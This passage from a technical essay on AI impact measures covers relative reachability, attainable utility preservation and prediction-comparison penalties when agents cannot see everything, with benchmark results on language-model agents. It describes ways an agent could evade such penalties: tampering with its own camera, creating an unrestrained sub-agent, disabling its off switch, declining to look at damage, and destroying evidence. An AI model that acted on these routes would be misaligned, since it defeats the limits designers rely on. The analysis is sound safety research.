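Computer scientists call this an expectimax over $m$ steps. The agent averages over what it might observe next, assumes it will then choose the best action for $u$, averages over the following observation, and so on. All the averages use the probabilities from the model $p$. The penalty compares two such values:

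$$\text{Penalty} = \sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)} \,\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\big]\Big|$$

In $h_{\text{action}}$ the agent takes the action and then waits until the end of its planning period, while in $h_{\text{inaction}}$ it waits from the start. The sum runs over all computable utility functions, and $\ell(u)$ is the length of the description of $u$, so simpler goals count for more. Nobody could compute this sum, so Turner proposed using a small set of goals in practice.

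Turner also proposed a unit for the penalty, equal to the impact of an action that uses a little energy to make one paperclip. The designer allows the agent a budget of $N$ such units. The agent subtracts each penalty, divided by the budget, from its utility. Since that utility cannot exceed 1, the agent will never choose an action whose scaled penalty is above 1.

In Turner's simplest example, an agent wants to paint a square, and there is a closet with a one-way door. The four goals are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it, each with weight 1/4. Painting rules out only the unpainted square, for a penalty of 1/4. Entering the closet rules out the painted square and being outside, for a penalty of 1/2. The agent has a budget of one impact unit, which equals a penalty of 0.5. Painting uses half a unit and gives a utility of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while entering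 the closet uses the whole unit and gives 0 − 1 = −1. The agent therefore paints the square and then does nothing.

These formulas work with any model that predicts observations from the history. In a POMDP, the required probability is $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$, the denominator of the belief update, so an agent that maintains a belief can already compute it. A neural network trained to predict the next camera image would also work, even if nobody could identify states inside it.

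Because the agent computes the penalty from its own predictions, the same action in the same world can receive very different penalties. Turner gives the example of an agent that can disable its off switch, where every goal is worth 0 once the agent is off. The penalty for disabling the switch is 0.95 if the agent thinks a human is 95% likely to switch it off, but 0.001 if it thinks the chance is 0.1%. Turner points out that the penalty rises again as soon as the agent sees the human reach for the switch. That helps only if the agent can see the human. In the post, Turner listed the danger of inaccurate models as an open question but guessed that they were not very likely to allow a large impact.

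In the hidden version of the corridor, the robot sees only its position, and swinging its arm never affects where it can go. Its model therefore predicts the same observations after a swing as after a no-op, whatever it does later. Every goal that depends only on later observations is equally attainable in both cases and adds nothing to the penalty, even if the swing broke a vase. If a lamp at the right end let the robot see the vase from there, the goal "see a vase" would add to the penalty. The robot starts with a belief of 0.1 that there is a vase, so a swing would reduce that goal's attainable utility from 0.1 to 0.

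Turner proved that if an action changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal, it also changes how well the agent can pursue at least one other goal, which may seem to rule out a zero penalty. A commenter on Turner's post pointed out that a much simpler way to find such a goal is to choose a utility function that is 1 for every history in which the agent takes the action and 0 for every history in which it takes the no-op instead. This works for any action in any environment, including a swing in an empty corridor, so the theorem does not show that the penalty tracks damage.

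The post's experiments do not test the observation version either. Turner ran AUP on seven gridworlds, with access to the simulator for planning, and used goals that each rewarded a particular board state.

### Is impact about the state of the world?

Krakovna commented on the 2018 post that the biggest difference between AUP and relative reachability was that AUP penalizes gains. Turner strongly disagreed, arguing that the biggest difference was that AUP is not about the state of the world. The argument continued in April 2019, when Turner started an online discussion about why other researchers were pessimistic about impact measures.

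Krakovna's first concern was that impact measures in the real world would mostly measure things nobody cares about, because a random reward function over detailed states would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner replied that this concern assumes goals about states. The version of AUP he had proposed for the real world has goals about observations, and a camera does not register individual molecules. He compared AUP to a calculator. The state of the solar system, which includes the calculator, determines what its display shows, but the calculation is not about the solar system.

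Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, answered that if AUP does not restrict effects on the world, "impact measure" is the wrong name for it, and suggested "optimisation regularisation technique" instead. Turner replied that AUP does limit impact, in the sense of how big a deal something is to somebody. Krakovna agreed with Filan about the name. She also could not reconcile Turner's description of the real-world version with the MDP version, in which the penalty is clearly a function of the state, and she asked for a definition of AUP in a POMDP as an intermediate case.

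Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, then helped clear up part of the disagreement. The penalty does depend on the state, since an agent that has taken over the world can achieve far more than one that has not. Turner's claim was that one can understand the main effects of AUP without thinking about states. Krakovna accepted this but concluded that AUP still depends on how designers describe the world. Suppose people care whether there is a vase in the room but not about its colour. A random reward function treats green and blue vases alike if the description leaves out colour, but it may reward only green ones if colour is included, which changes the penalty. She argued that relative reachability has the same weakness and the same remedy, as long as it can count reaching any state with a vase as one achievement.

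When goals are about observations, the sensors partly determine this choice. They may not detect the air molecules, but as Krakovna noted, they may also miss a poisonous gas.

Turner also argued that the state of the world is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose someone could either rotate a distant shell of the universe that nobody will ever visit or ruin the Earth while sparing what you personally need to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum penalty because none of the earlier states can be reached again, but almost everyone would say that ruining the Earth matters more. In an illustrated essay from 2019, Turner adds that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who had no idea what anything is made of. He concludes that impact is a change in agents' ability to get what they want.

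This is a good argument against comparing detailed states, but it does not show that goals about observations are an adequate substitute. The owner of a vase wants the vase and would not be satisfied with a convincing picture of it. AUP uses the agent's ability to get certain observations as a proxy for the owner's ability to get what they want, and Turner needs a reason to expect the two abilities to change together.

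Turner's reason is that forms of power, such as money, energy and not being switched off, help with almost any goal, so an agent that gains or loses them changes its ability to achieve even meaningless goals. This is plausible when an agent takes over, but much less so when it breaks a vase. Turner discusses an agent whose auxiliary goals reward random patterns of pixels. If someone paints part of a wall yellow, the agent can look at another part of the room, so its ability to achieve those goals hardly changes. He counts this in AUP's favour, because the paint does no harm. But the agent could also look away from a broken vase. Shah observed that AUP penalizes ordinary irreversible acts such as painting a wall much less than relative reachability does, even when relative reachability also counts gains. That would suit a designer who mainly fears that an agent will seize power, but it gives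 little protection against the accidents that Amodei and colleagues wanted an impact measure to prevent.

### An agent that controls what it sees

Stuart Armstrong raised a more serious objection within days of the 2018 post. If all the auxiliary goals are about observations, an agent that controls its own observations can keep those goals exactly as attainable as before while changing the rest of the world in any way. Turner calls this observational wireheading.

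AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so the agent could not avoid the penalty just by taking over the camera. Suppose that if it did nothing, the agent could achieve "see blue" to a degree of 0.6 and "see red" to a degree of 0.3. A screen in front of the camera that can show anything would raise both to 1, adding 0.4 and 0.7 to the penalty before weighting. To avoid this, the agent needs a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and limits it to 0.6 for blue and 0.3 for red. The penalty is then 0, whatever happens on the other side of the screen.

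In Armstrong's version, the agent's first action creates a sub-agent that pursues the main goal without restraint. Armstrong assumes that the agent's later observations have the same probabilities as if it had done nothing. Some utility functions may reward creating the sub-agent, so he pairs each utility function with a twin in which creating the sub-agent and taking a completely harmless action are swapped. The twin is almost as simple as the original, so it has almost the same weight. The penalty for an almost maximally disruptive action, summed over all the pairs, is therefore about the same as for a harmless one.

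Armstrong argues that the sub-agent's work can still increase the main goal's value, even though that goal is also a function of the history. The goal could be the agent's best guess, given its history, of how many paperclips exist. The agent knows it has created a sub-agent that makes paperclips, so its best guess rises even if it never sees the paperclips.

Goals about the state avoid this particular trick, because a picture of a vase does not satisfy a goal about the vase itself. This works only if the agent gets the state from a source other than the sensors it has tampered with. The gridworlds provide the state directly, but a real robot has no such source.

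### Does intent verification solve the problem?

Turner replied by proposing a second test, called intent verification. For each action, the agent compares how well it could achieve its main goal after acting with how well it could after doing nothing. An action that does not strictly improve this ability receives a penalty of 1.01, which is enough to rule it out. Turner reasoned that building a device to evade the penalty requires steps that contribute nothing to the main goal. The test works only if actions are fairly small, because a single large action could include both useful work and building the device. For large actions, Turner suggested allowing the agent only to do nothing or to take the action that an unrestrained agent would choose. An unrestrained agent would have no use for the device, and the ordinary penalty would still stop the agent from taking over.

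Armstrong answered that the test cannot distinguish evasion from honest restraint, because any plan that doesn't maximize the main goal, if divided finely enough, includes steps that work against it. Turner replied that a suboptimal action, such as making one paperclip, can still be better than doing nothing. Armstrong responded with the example of an agent that orders one paperclip from a machine, which then asks if the agent is sure it doesn't want more. A low-impact agent says yes. That answer does not help to maximize paperclips, and neither does agreeing to let the machine control the agent's observations. One paperclip is a better outcome than none, but the test compares what the agent could still achieve. Before answering, the agent can still ask for a thousand paperclips, so turning them down does not improve its prospects, and the test as written would block this harmless answer.

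Shah found a related problem. If the environment is deterministic and the agent can carry out its plan at any time, starting now does not improve its prospects over starting one step later, so the agent will wait until the last possible moment. Turner agreed, but did not expect such environments to be common.

The test may also allow things it should block. Armstrong's sub-agent makes paperclips, so creating it in one step improves the agent's prospects. In that case Turner has to rely on the rule for large actions, and he conceded that working with such large actions doesn't make much sense. With small actions, the agent might build a machine in which every part both produces paperclips and helps to control the camera, so that each step passes the test.

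Intent verification therefore makes observational wireheading harder, but Turner did not prove that it prevents such wireheading. His post leaves open whether the simple version is sufficient. He thought that version might be too strict, which he preferred to too lax. The formula in the 2019 paper does not include intent verification.

Armstrong thought the obvious repair was to replace the general set of goals with goals that measure important facts about the world. He had already proposed a low-impact method that relies on a very long list of such facts. This repair would also work in the hidden corridor. One such goal is "my best estimate, given everything I have done and observed, that there is an intact vase". Its value falls from 0.1 to 0 when the robot swings its arm, although the robot sees no difference. But a designer who uses this goal has to decide that vases matter, and the robot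 needs a model to estimate how likely an intact vase is, given its history. In a POMDP, that probability comes from a belief over states.

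## What goes wrong when part of the world is hidden?

The simplest way to use an impact measure on a robot that cannot see everything is to replace the states in the formulas with the robot's observations. The program still returns a number at every step, but that number can be badly wrong. Some of the errors come from this substitution, but others would remain even if the formulas used states, because the robot does not know which state it is in.

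### Different states that look the same

In the hidden version of the corridor, the robot sees only whether it is at the left or the right end, so the four states give just two observations. The robot can reach both ends if it waits, and it can still reach both after swinging its arm. With observations in place of states, the relative reachability penalty for the swing is

$$d_{RR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(1-1,\,0) + \max(1-1,\,0)\big) = 0$$

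A robot that can see the vase gets a penalty of 0.5 for breaking it, but the penalty is 0 if the vase is hidden from the robot. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) with goals about observations also gives a penalty of 0 when the vase is hidden. Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ doesn't help, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

A room that is only partly hidden can be worse, because the penalty is then lower for damage in the hidden part. In the room with two vases, relative reachability gives 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. If a curtain hides one of them, the robot can tell only whether the visible vase is intact or broken. The penalty is still 0.5 for breaking the visible vase, but it is 0 for breaking the hidden one and 0.5 for breaking both. If the robot can go through the visible vase or take a slightly longer route through the curtain, a large enough $\beta$ will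 send it through the curtain, even if it doesn't tamper with its camera.

For a software agent, the interface determines which states look the same. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which studies tool interfaces for language-model agents, points out that two interfaces to one system may make different distinctions visible to the same agent. For example, one delete command might return a list of the deleted files, while another returns only the word "done". With the second command, deleting a folder with one temporary file looks the same as deleting a folder with a year of photographs.

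### One state that looks like two

Observations can also differ when nothing in the corridor has changed. Suppose the corridor is empty and there is a speck of dust on the robot's camera lens. Swinging the arm shakes the speck off for good. Before the swing, the robot can get four kinds of image, from the left or the right end and with or without the speck. Afterwards it can get only the two without the speck, so the penalty is 0.5, the same as if the robot had broken a vase.

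AUP makes the same mistake if its goals are "see the speck" and "be at the left end". With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE is 0.45, the same as for breaking a visible vase. The two cases are mathematically alike because the robot can remove the speck or the vase but cannot put either back.

Random noise can instead make the reachability penalty almost the same for every action, so the penalty no longer affects which action the robot chooses. A camera image has millions of pixels, and if each one flickers slightly, the robot will practically never get the same image twice. Whatever it does, it will not recover the exact image that waiting would have produced.

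The designer can try to fix this by treating similar images as the same, using the distance between states that Krakovna and colleagues proposed for large environments. But a step to the side changes almost every pixel, while a crack in a vase changes only a few. If the distance counts changed pixels, any tolerance wide enough to cover the step will also cover the crack.

### An unknown baseline

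Now suppose the robot can see the vase, which stands beside an open door, but cannot see the hallway outside. If someone in the hallway is about to walk in, they will knock the vase over. Otherwise, it will stay where it is. The robot can't tell what would happen if it did nothing, even though it knows exactly what its own swing would do.

An impact measure can compare the outcomes a few steps later, when the person would already have come in. If someone was in the hallway, the vase is broken in the baseline too, so the correct penalty for breaking it is 0. If the hallway was empty, the correct penalty is 0.5.

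In a similar example in the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, the person's presence depended on chance. Here the person is already in the hallway, so a robot that could see the hallway could make the right comparison.

The robot could guess instead. Suppose there is someone in the hallway one time in ten, and the robot always assumes that the hallway is empty. Its predicted inaction baseline then contains an intact vase. When a person comes in and knocks the vase over, the robot receives a penalty of 0.5 at every later step for something it did not do. It can avoid the penalty by blocking the door, which is the kind of interference this baseline was supposed to prevent. If the robot always assumes that someone is coming, it can break the vase without a penalty, even though nine times in ten the vase would otherwise have survived.

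Remembering earlier no-ops, as the future-task agents did, doesn't solve the problem either. In this room, the same view of the vase and the door has sometimes been followed by a broken vase and sometimes by an intact one. A randomly chosen memory would show an intact vase about nine times in ten, no matter who is in the hallway. The stepwise baseline limits the error, because the robot predicts again at every step and can account for the person once they are in view.

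### Damage discovered late

Suppose the corridor is dark and has a lamp. At step 1 the robot swings its arm and breaks a vase it cannot see. At step 5 it turns on the lamp and sees the shards. The penalty belongs at step 1, but at that point the robot has no evidence that it has broken anything.

With the stepwise baseline, the robot is never penalized for the broken vase, because at step 5 it compares turning on the lamp with leaving it off, and the vase is broken either way.

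Inaction rollouts would not help in the dark corridor. They detect damage that happens after the action, but here the vase breaks immediately and the robot finds out later. If the robot's model at step 1 does not include a vase, a rollout from step 1 will not show one breaking.

If the baseline runs from the start of the episode, the robot is penalized only after it turns on the lamp. From then on it knows that the vase would have been intact if it had done nothing, so it receives a penalty of 0.5 at every step. With $\beta = 2$ and ten steps left, it loses 10 units of reward. It would lose nothing by leaving the lamp off, so the penalty gives it a reason not to look.

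Reinforcement learning can handle delayed consequences, so in principle the robot could learn over many episodes that swinging in the dark leads to a penalty later, but only if it remembers whether it has swung. If the table of values from the gridworld experiments has an entry for each observation instead of each state, "left end, dark" has the same entry before and after the swing. Swinging and waiting then get the same long-run value, and only the value of turning on the lamp falls.

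Often someone else discovers the damage after the episode has ended. If a user finds an emptied file the next morning, there may be no step left at which to penalize the agent.

### No complete list of states

Relative reachability divides by the number of states, which nobody may know when the agent starts work. Suppose the robot can see the vase from anywhere in the corridor, so it has four observations and the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5. It then discovers a lift to 96 other rooms, from which it cannot see the vase. Each room adds one observation, and the robot can reach every room whether or not the vase is intact. Breaking the vase still removes two observations, but now out of 100:

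$$d_{RR} = \tfrac{2}{100} = 0.02$$

The robot has broken the same vase, but the penalty is 25 times smaller, so a $\beta$ that worked in the corridor may now be far too low. With proper states, the penalty would not have changed, because each of the 98 places would count twice, once with the vase intact and once with it broken, and the swing would remove 98 of the 196 states.

An average that weights every state equally is undefined if the number of states is unlimited, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. A database field that can hold text of any length makes the number of states unlimited. Unequal weights that add up to 1 still work, but the designer must decide which losses matter most. AUP needs a list of states if the designer draws a random number for every state, as in the 2019 experiments, but not if its goals are rules that apply to any new observation, such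 as "see a vase".

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents in open-ended environments because the measures require observing states. He proposes regulating the length of the action sequences that agents carry out autonomously, since an agent can always observe its own actions. In the simplest version, regulators allow sequences of up to $T$ actions if experience shows that any sequence of up to $T-1$ actions has very low risk.

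This rule does not require anyone to list or observe states, but it assumes that each single action is harmless under normal conditions, because developers can exclude the harmful ones. A swing in the dark corridor is a single action that does harm only if a vase is there, so the rule does little to prevent ordinary side effects. Osogami is concerned with human extinction, which one harmless-looking action is less likely to cause.

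### When seeing less helps

Limited perception can also be useful, as Krakovna argued in the 2019 online discussion. If an agent cannot see air molecules, states that differ only in the molecules' positions look the same to it, as they do to people. Merging states in this way helps when nobody cares about the difference between them, but it causes a failure when somebody does, as it did when it hid the vase.

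She also pointed out that people care about some things they find hard to perceive, such as a poisonous gas, so limiting an agent to human perception could be a mistake. Suppose a laboratory robot can open a valve that releases an odourless gas, and nobody can recover the gas. A penalty computed from camera images is 0, because the room looks the same before and after. With a detector that reads either "gas" or "no gas", the penalty is 0.5 if the robot can reach both readings before opening the valve and only "gas" afterwards. With an instrument that measures every substance in the air to one part per billion, even opening a window could make earlier readings unreachable.

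The best sensor for the penalty is therefore one that detects what people care about and little else. For this reason, Krakovna suspected that no impact measure could be both useful and completely neutral about human values. She still thought an impact measure would be worthwhile if it were easier to design than an agent that learns human values in general.

Hiding small details does not remove every irrelevant effect, because small causes can have large consequences. Krakovna gives an example of this butterfly effect in which taking a different route to work may change which people are born. Naiff and Goel describe how lifting a finger could slightly change the weather and delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a genetically different person is born. Lindner and colleagues observe that such effects can also appear in a coarse description of the world, for instance as different weather.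 If a penalty counted all of them, no action would have a low impact.

A robot can benefit from not seeing the exact state of the atmosphere. It cannot tell whether lifting its arm will cause or prevent a storm next year, so it predicts the same probability of a storm whether or not it lifts its arm. A penalty that compares these probabilities is therefore close to 0. Naiff and Goel recommend counting only predictable effects, and Krakovna thinks people assign responsibility similarly. We blame a pedestrian who walks into a busy street for the accident that follows, but not one who is struck by a brick from a nearby building.

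Krakovna worried that an agent might deliberately cause butterfly effects if they carried no penalty. An agent can only aim at results it can predict, so it would have to plan with a better model than the one used for the penalty. If it uses the same model for both, the greater danger is that it will act carelessly, for example by pouring an unfamiliar chemical into a river because its model predicts no particular harm.

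The easiest solution Krakovna could see was to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would make the agent less useful. Lindner and colleagues reject this because an agent needs to predict consequences to avoid side effects. They would prefer a deviation measure that distinguishes a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane. Such a measure would let the agent use everything it can see, but someone would have to specify which changes are harmful.

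### Agents in a business database

Language-model agents already work in systems where many effects of an action are hidden. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, user accounts and support requests. The installation contained more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, programs that change the database when certain conditions hold.

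In one example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to a user. The first assignment leaves the user with more than three items, so a workflow lowers the user's security clearance. This triggers another workflow, which removes any equipment that requires a higher clearance. The second assignment now violates a rule that the user must have sufficient clearance, but the agent sees only two success messages.

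The benchmark has 50 tasks of this kind, five variations on each of ten templates. They take 13 actions on average, and each is designed so that hidden workflows may lead to a violation of a stated constraint. In one condition, Gupta and colleagues showed the agents only the responses of their tools. In the other, they also gave the agents a log of the database changes after each action, with the old and new values. The table gives the percentage of all tasks.

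| Model | Completed, no log | Completed without a violation, no log | Completed, with log | Completed without a violation, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |

Across the four models, the share of completed tasks that involved a violation fell from 83% without the log to 56% with it. Since the tasks were the same in both conditions, this is good evidence that hidden changes caused many of the violations. But the log did not prevent most of them. The agents lost track of records that changed several times, and they generally did not try to undo violations. Even with the log, they could not see the workflow rules or the changes in some technical system tables.

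In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues gave three models a series of actions and asked which database entries would change. On average, only 18% to 22% of the entries in either the predicted or the actual list of changes were in both. In one logged example, updating a single support incident produced 88 changes in four tables.

These figures are weak evidence of how often side effects occur in everyday use, because the tasks were deliberate traps and the instructions told the agents to follow a given order of actions. The benchmark also counts only violations of stated constraints, not all unrequested changes, and the models date from late 2025. None of the agents had an impact penalty, but a penalty computed only from the tool responses would have missed the same hidden changes.

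An agent that can see all the data may still cause side effects if it does not know which changes the user wants. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested eleven models in a simulated office where nothing was hidden. When asked to reply to a customer's complaint, four of them also added a comment to a linked support ticket, which nobody had requested.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) checked tasks that only required agents to look something up, and found far fewer changes that nobody had asked for. An agent working through a command line changed something in 9 of 465 such tasks, and one using ready-made tools did so in 2 of 466. The audit counted the changes that the agents requested, not those that the platform might make in response, so it would count the update to the support incident as one change instead of 88.

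## Can impact be defined by comparing predictions with and without the agent's action?

A penalty computed from observations can miss a broken vase, and one computed from states needs information the agent may not have. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes comparing predictions instead. The agent predicts how the future would probably look if the agent were on and if it were off. The closer the two predictions are, the lower its impact. The paper's title page is dated 2015, about three years before relative reachability and AUP.

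### A switch that can fail

The agent maximizes

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ measures how well it does its task, $R$ is the penalty and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty, like $\beta$ in relative reachability. Armstrong and Levinstein want $u$ to have an upper limit, so that no gain in $u$ can justify an enormous penalty.

In one proposal, the signal that starts the agent travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it, so the world without the agent is a real possibility. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't. The agent compares its probabilities for the future given $X$ with those given $\neg X$. It doesn't have to observe the state of the world to do this, but it needs a model that assigns the probabilities.

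Conditional probabilities can mislead the agent. Suppose the signal usually fails because of a power cut. If the agent is off, that is evidence that other machines are off too, so the agent would seem to be keeping them running. Armstrong and Levinstein note that a designer could instead ask what the failure would cause, rather than what it would be evidence for. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses a similar causal comparison. The agent intervenes on an outcome in its own world model and computes the difference in expected value.

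Another problem is that if the agent failed to start, its builders would probably try again. The world used for comparison would then also contain the agent, only a little later, so a disruptive plan might look like no change. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to separate techniques for making the agent ignore such second attempts.

Comparing probabilities keeps butterfly effects out of the penalty. In one example, the agent makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice, and Alice wins. The agent could not have predicted this, so the breakfast adds nothing to the penalty.

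### Twenty billion questions

In the first version of the penalty, the designer describes the world with an enormous list of variables. Armstrong and Levinstein call this "twenty billion questions" and suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values that these variables take in world $w$, the penalty is

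$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

The agent computes the difference for every possible combination of values and takes the largest.

Suppose an agent has to remove spam from a company's email, and the list contains three yes-or-no questions about tomorrow: whether the mail server will be running, whether the Shanghai index will rise, and whether it will rain in Dhaka. Without the agent, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, and the three answers are independent. The agent can filter the messages one by one, which removes 95% of the spam and lightens the server's load, raising the probability that it will be running to 0.97. The agent could also shut the server down, which removes all the spam.

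Neither plan affects the index, so each row of the table stands for two equally likely combinations, one where the index rises and one where it doesn't.

| Combination | Agent off | Filter messages | Shut down server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server running, no rain | 0.38 | 0.388 | 0 |
| Server running, rain | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0 |
| Server down, no rain | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.4 |
| Server down, rain | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.1 |

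The largest difference is 0.008 for filtering and 0.38 for shutting down. If $u$ is the share of spam removed and $\mu = 10$, filtering scores 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.87 and shutting down scores 1 − 3.8 = −2.8, so the agent filters.

The agent only has to estimate how likely different values of these variables are, and never has to measure them. The designer's definitions can also be imperfect. For example, the stock exchange variable can be defined as whatever signal arrives on a particular wire, even in worlds with no exchange. But the list must leave out anything that would directly show whether the agent is on, such as its electricity consumption.

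A flaw in the formula is that adding unrelated variables can shrink the penalty. If the agent doesn't affect an extra variable and it is as unpredictable as a coin toss, including it halves every probability in the table, and therefore the penalty. With 20 such variables, the penalty for shutting down the server is less than 0.0000004, and the agent shuts it down. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. One such version adds up all the differences and halves the total, which gives 0.02 for filtering and 0.95 for shutting down, however many unrelated variables are on the list.

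### Differences in expected utility

A second version replaces the list with a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions and a large set $\mathcal{F}$ of facts that could hold whether or not the agent is on:

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\, \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S}, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S}, \neg X)\big|$$

The agent assumes that some of the facts are true and calculates how much its being on changes the expected value of each utility function. It needs the facts because a change may not show up in an overall average. Suppose it rains in Dhaka on 20% of days, and the agent manipulates the Shanghai index so that the index always rises on those days and rises on 37.5% of dry days. The overall probability of a rise is still 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, so the overall expected value of a utility function that rewards a rise doesn't change.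 Given rain in Dhaka, however, that function's expected value goes from 0.5 to 1.

This resembles AUP, but AUP compares how well the agent could pursue each goal, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein compare how things will probably turn out. An agent that acquired the power to shut down every server in the country, but was certain never to use it, would receive a large penalty under AUP and perhaps none under their measure. They suggest letting the agent, or another superintelligence, choose a set of utility functions broad enough to include whatever people may care about, but the quality of the penalty then depends on how well that set is chosen.

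### Leaving no trace

In a third version, Armstrong and Levinstein define an agent as having low impact if an ideal reasoner, examining the world 50 years later, could not tell whether the agent had been on. They argue by analogy that if nobody today can tell from the evidence whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. The agent can't do the ideal reasoner's calculations, so it estimates their results.

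An ideal reasoner with all the evidence might detect any agent, however careful. The penalty therefore depends on how large a random sample of the evidence the reasoner needs before the sample is more than ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Shutting down the mail server reveals the agent at once, because a stopped server is 20 times as likely with the agent as without it. Filtering only raises the probability of a running server from 0.95 to 0.97, so the reasoner would need records of the server from hundreds of independent days. Armstrong and Levinstein call the required fraction of the evidence $R$. Because $R$ is larger for an agent that is harder to detect, a designer would have to subtract something like $1 - R$ rather than $R$ itself.

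An action can cause harm without being detectable. The murder of the forgotten Londoner would count as low impact if it left no evidence, so an agent would have a reason to destroy evidence if that were easier than avoiding harm.

The same paper also considers comparing only the shapes of the two probability distributions, since a powerful agent would concentrate probability on a few outcomes. It concedes that an agent might produce a distribution whose shape looks harmless and still reorganise the world around its task.

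### Allowing some impact

Even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of AI, and a strict penalty would count those effects. There may therefore be no value of $\mu$ that both allows useful work and prevents damage, so Armstrong and Levinstein propose exceptions to the penalty. If the agent's job is to send a message $O$, it can compare $P(V_w \mid X, O)$ with $P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)$, where a random generator might have sent the same message if the agent had been off. The content of the message then adds nothing to the penalty, even though it can be as dangerous as before, but any other change is still penalized.

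In another example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and two agents, Alice and Bob, each compute one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each assumes the other is off. A laser with only one correct coordinate will miss, so each agent gives the right answer expecting it to change nothing, and together they save the planet. This works only if they cannot observe each other. If Alice were a robot that could walk into Bob's room, she would see that he was on while having to act as if he were off, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect her behaviour to become undefined.

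### Unlisted variables and planetary orbits

Suppose the spam agent filters the messages and also deletes everyone's archived mail. The archive isn't on the list, and deleting it affects none of the three variables, so the penalty is still 0.008. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the length of the list to prevent this kind of loophole, reasoning that an agent taking over the world would disturb many of the variables before it could control them all. That is reasonable for takeovers, but an agent could delete an archive or break a vase without disturbing the stock exchange or the rotation of Io.

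If the list includes the vase, the robot in the hidden corridor gets a penalty for swinging its arm, as it would under AUP with a goal about the robot's best estimate.

The designer also has to decide how much each variable counts. Naiff and Goel quote an objection that Armstrong raised in 2021, in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. The Earth has about ten trillion times the mass of all the people on it, so if impact means displaced mass, killing everyone is trivial by comparison. Comparing probabilities doesn't solve this. The halved sum of differences can't exceed 1, and if the list includes the orbits, an agent that is certain to shift them has already reached that maximum, so killing everyone would add nothing. The designer can leave the orbits out, but only by deciding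 that people don't care about them. Naiff and Goel conclude that measuring impact requires specifying what matters to humans.

### Errors in the predictions

An error about something the agent doesn't affect, such as the weather in Dhaka, usually appears in both predictions and cancels out. The dangerous errors are about the agent's own effects. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose model loses track of an obstacle and predicts a clear path, so the robot may not have time to stop.

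Current language models often make errors of this kind. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models recorded runs of agents doing digital office work or simulated household tasks, and asked them to predict whether the current action, or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. Overall accuracy could be fairly high because most actions were harmless, but the models often missed risky ones, and several did much worse after the first action.

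In another test, Zhao and colleagues used predictions to block an agent's actions. With the language model Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score on the office tasks rose from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When they inverted the predictions, the safety score rose to 90.1, but the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done can look safe even if the predictions are wrong, so a low rate of side effects would not show that a penalty uses accurate predictions. This evidence about impact penalties is indirect, because these guardrails predict whether an action will break a rule, not how its outcome would differ from that of inaction.

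### Predicting observations instead of states

In the POMDP version of impact measures that Naiff and Goel outlined in 2023, the agent knows neither the transition function nor the observation function. It has only an imperfect model and an impact measure:

$$\tilde{T}: \mathcal{O}^{<\mathbb{N}} \times A \to \Delta\mathcal{O}, \qquad d: \mathcal{O}^{<\mathbb{N}} \times \mathcal{O}^{<\mathbb{N}} \to \mathbb{R}$$

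$\mathcal{O}^{<\mathbb{N}}$ is the set of finite sequences of observations, and $\Delta\mathcal{O}$ is the set of probability distributions over the next observation. The agent uses $\tilde{T}$ to predict what it would observe after an action and what it would observe after doing nothing, and $d$ turns the difference between the two predicted sequences into a number. The agent is supposed to learn $d$ from human data.

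As written, these definitions leave out the agent's past actions. In the hidden corridor, swinging and waiting therefore give identical sequences, so $d$ can't distinguish them, however much human data it is trained on. Adding the actions to the sequences would fix this, because people could then teach the robot that swinging an arm in the dark is risky. *PoE-World* (2025), a paper on learning world models, conditions its predictions on all past observations and actions, and notes that this is mathematically equivalent to a POMDP.

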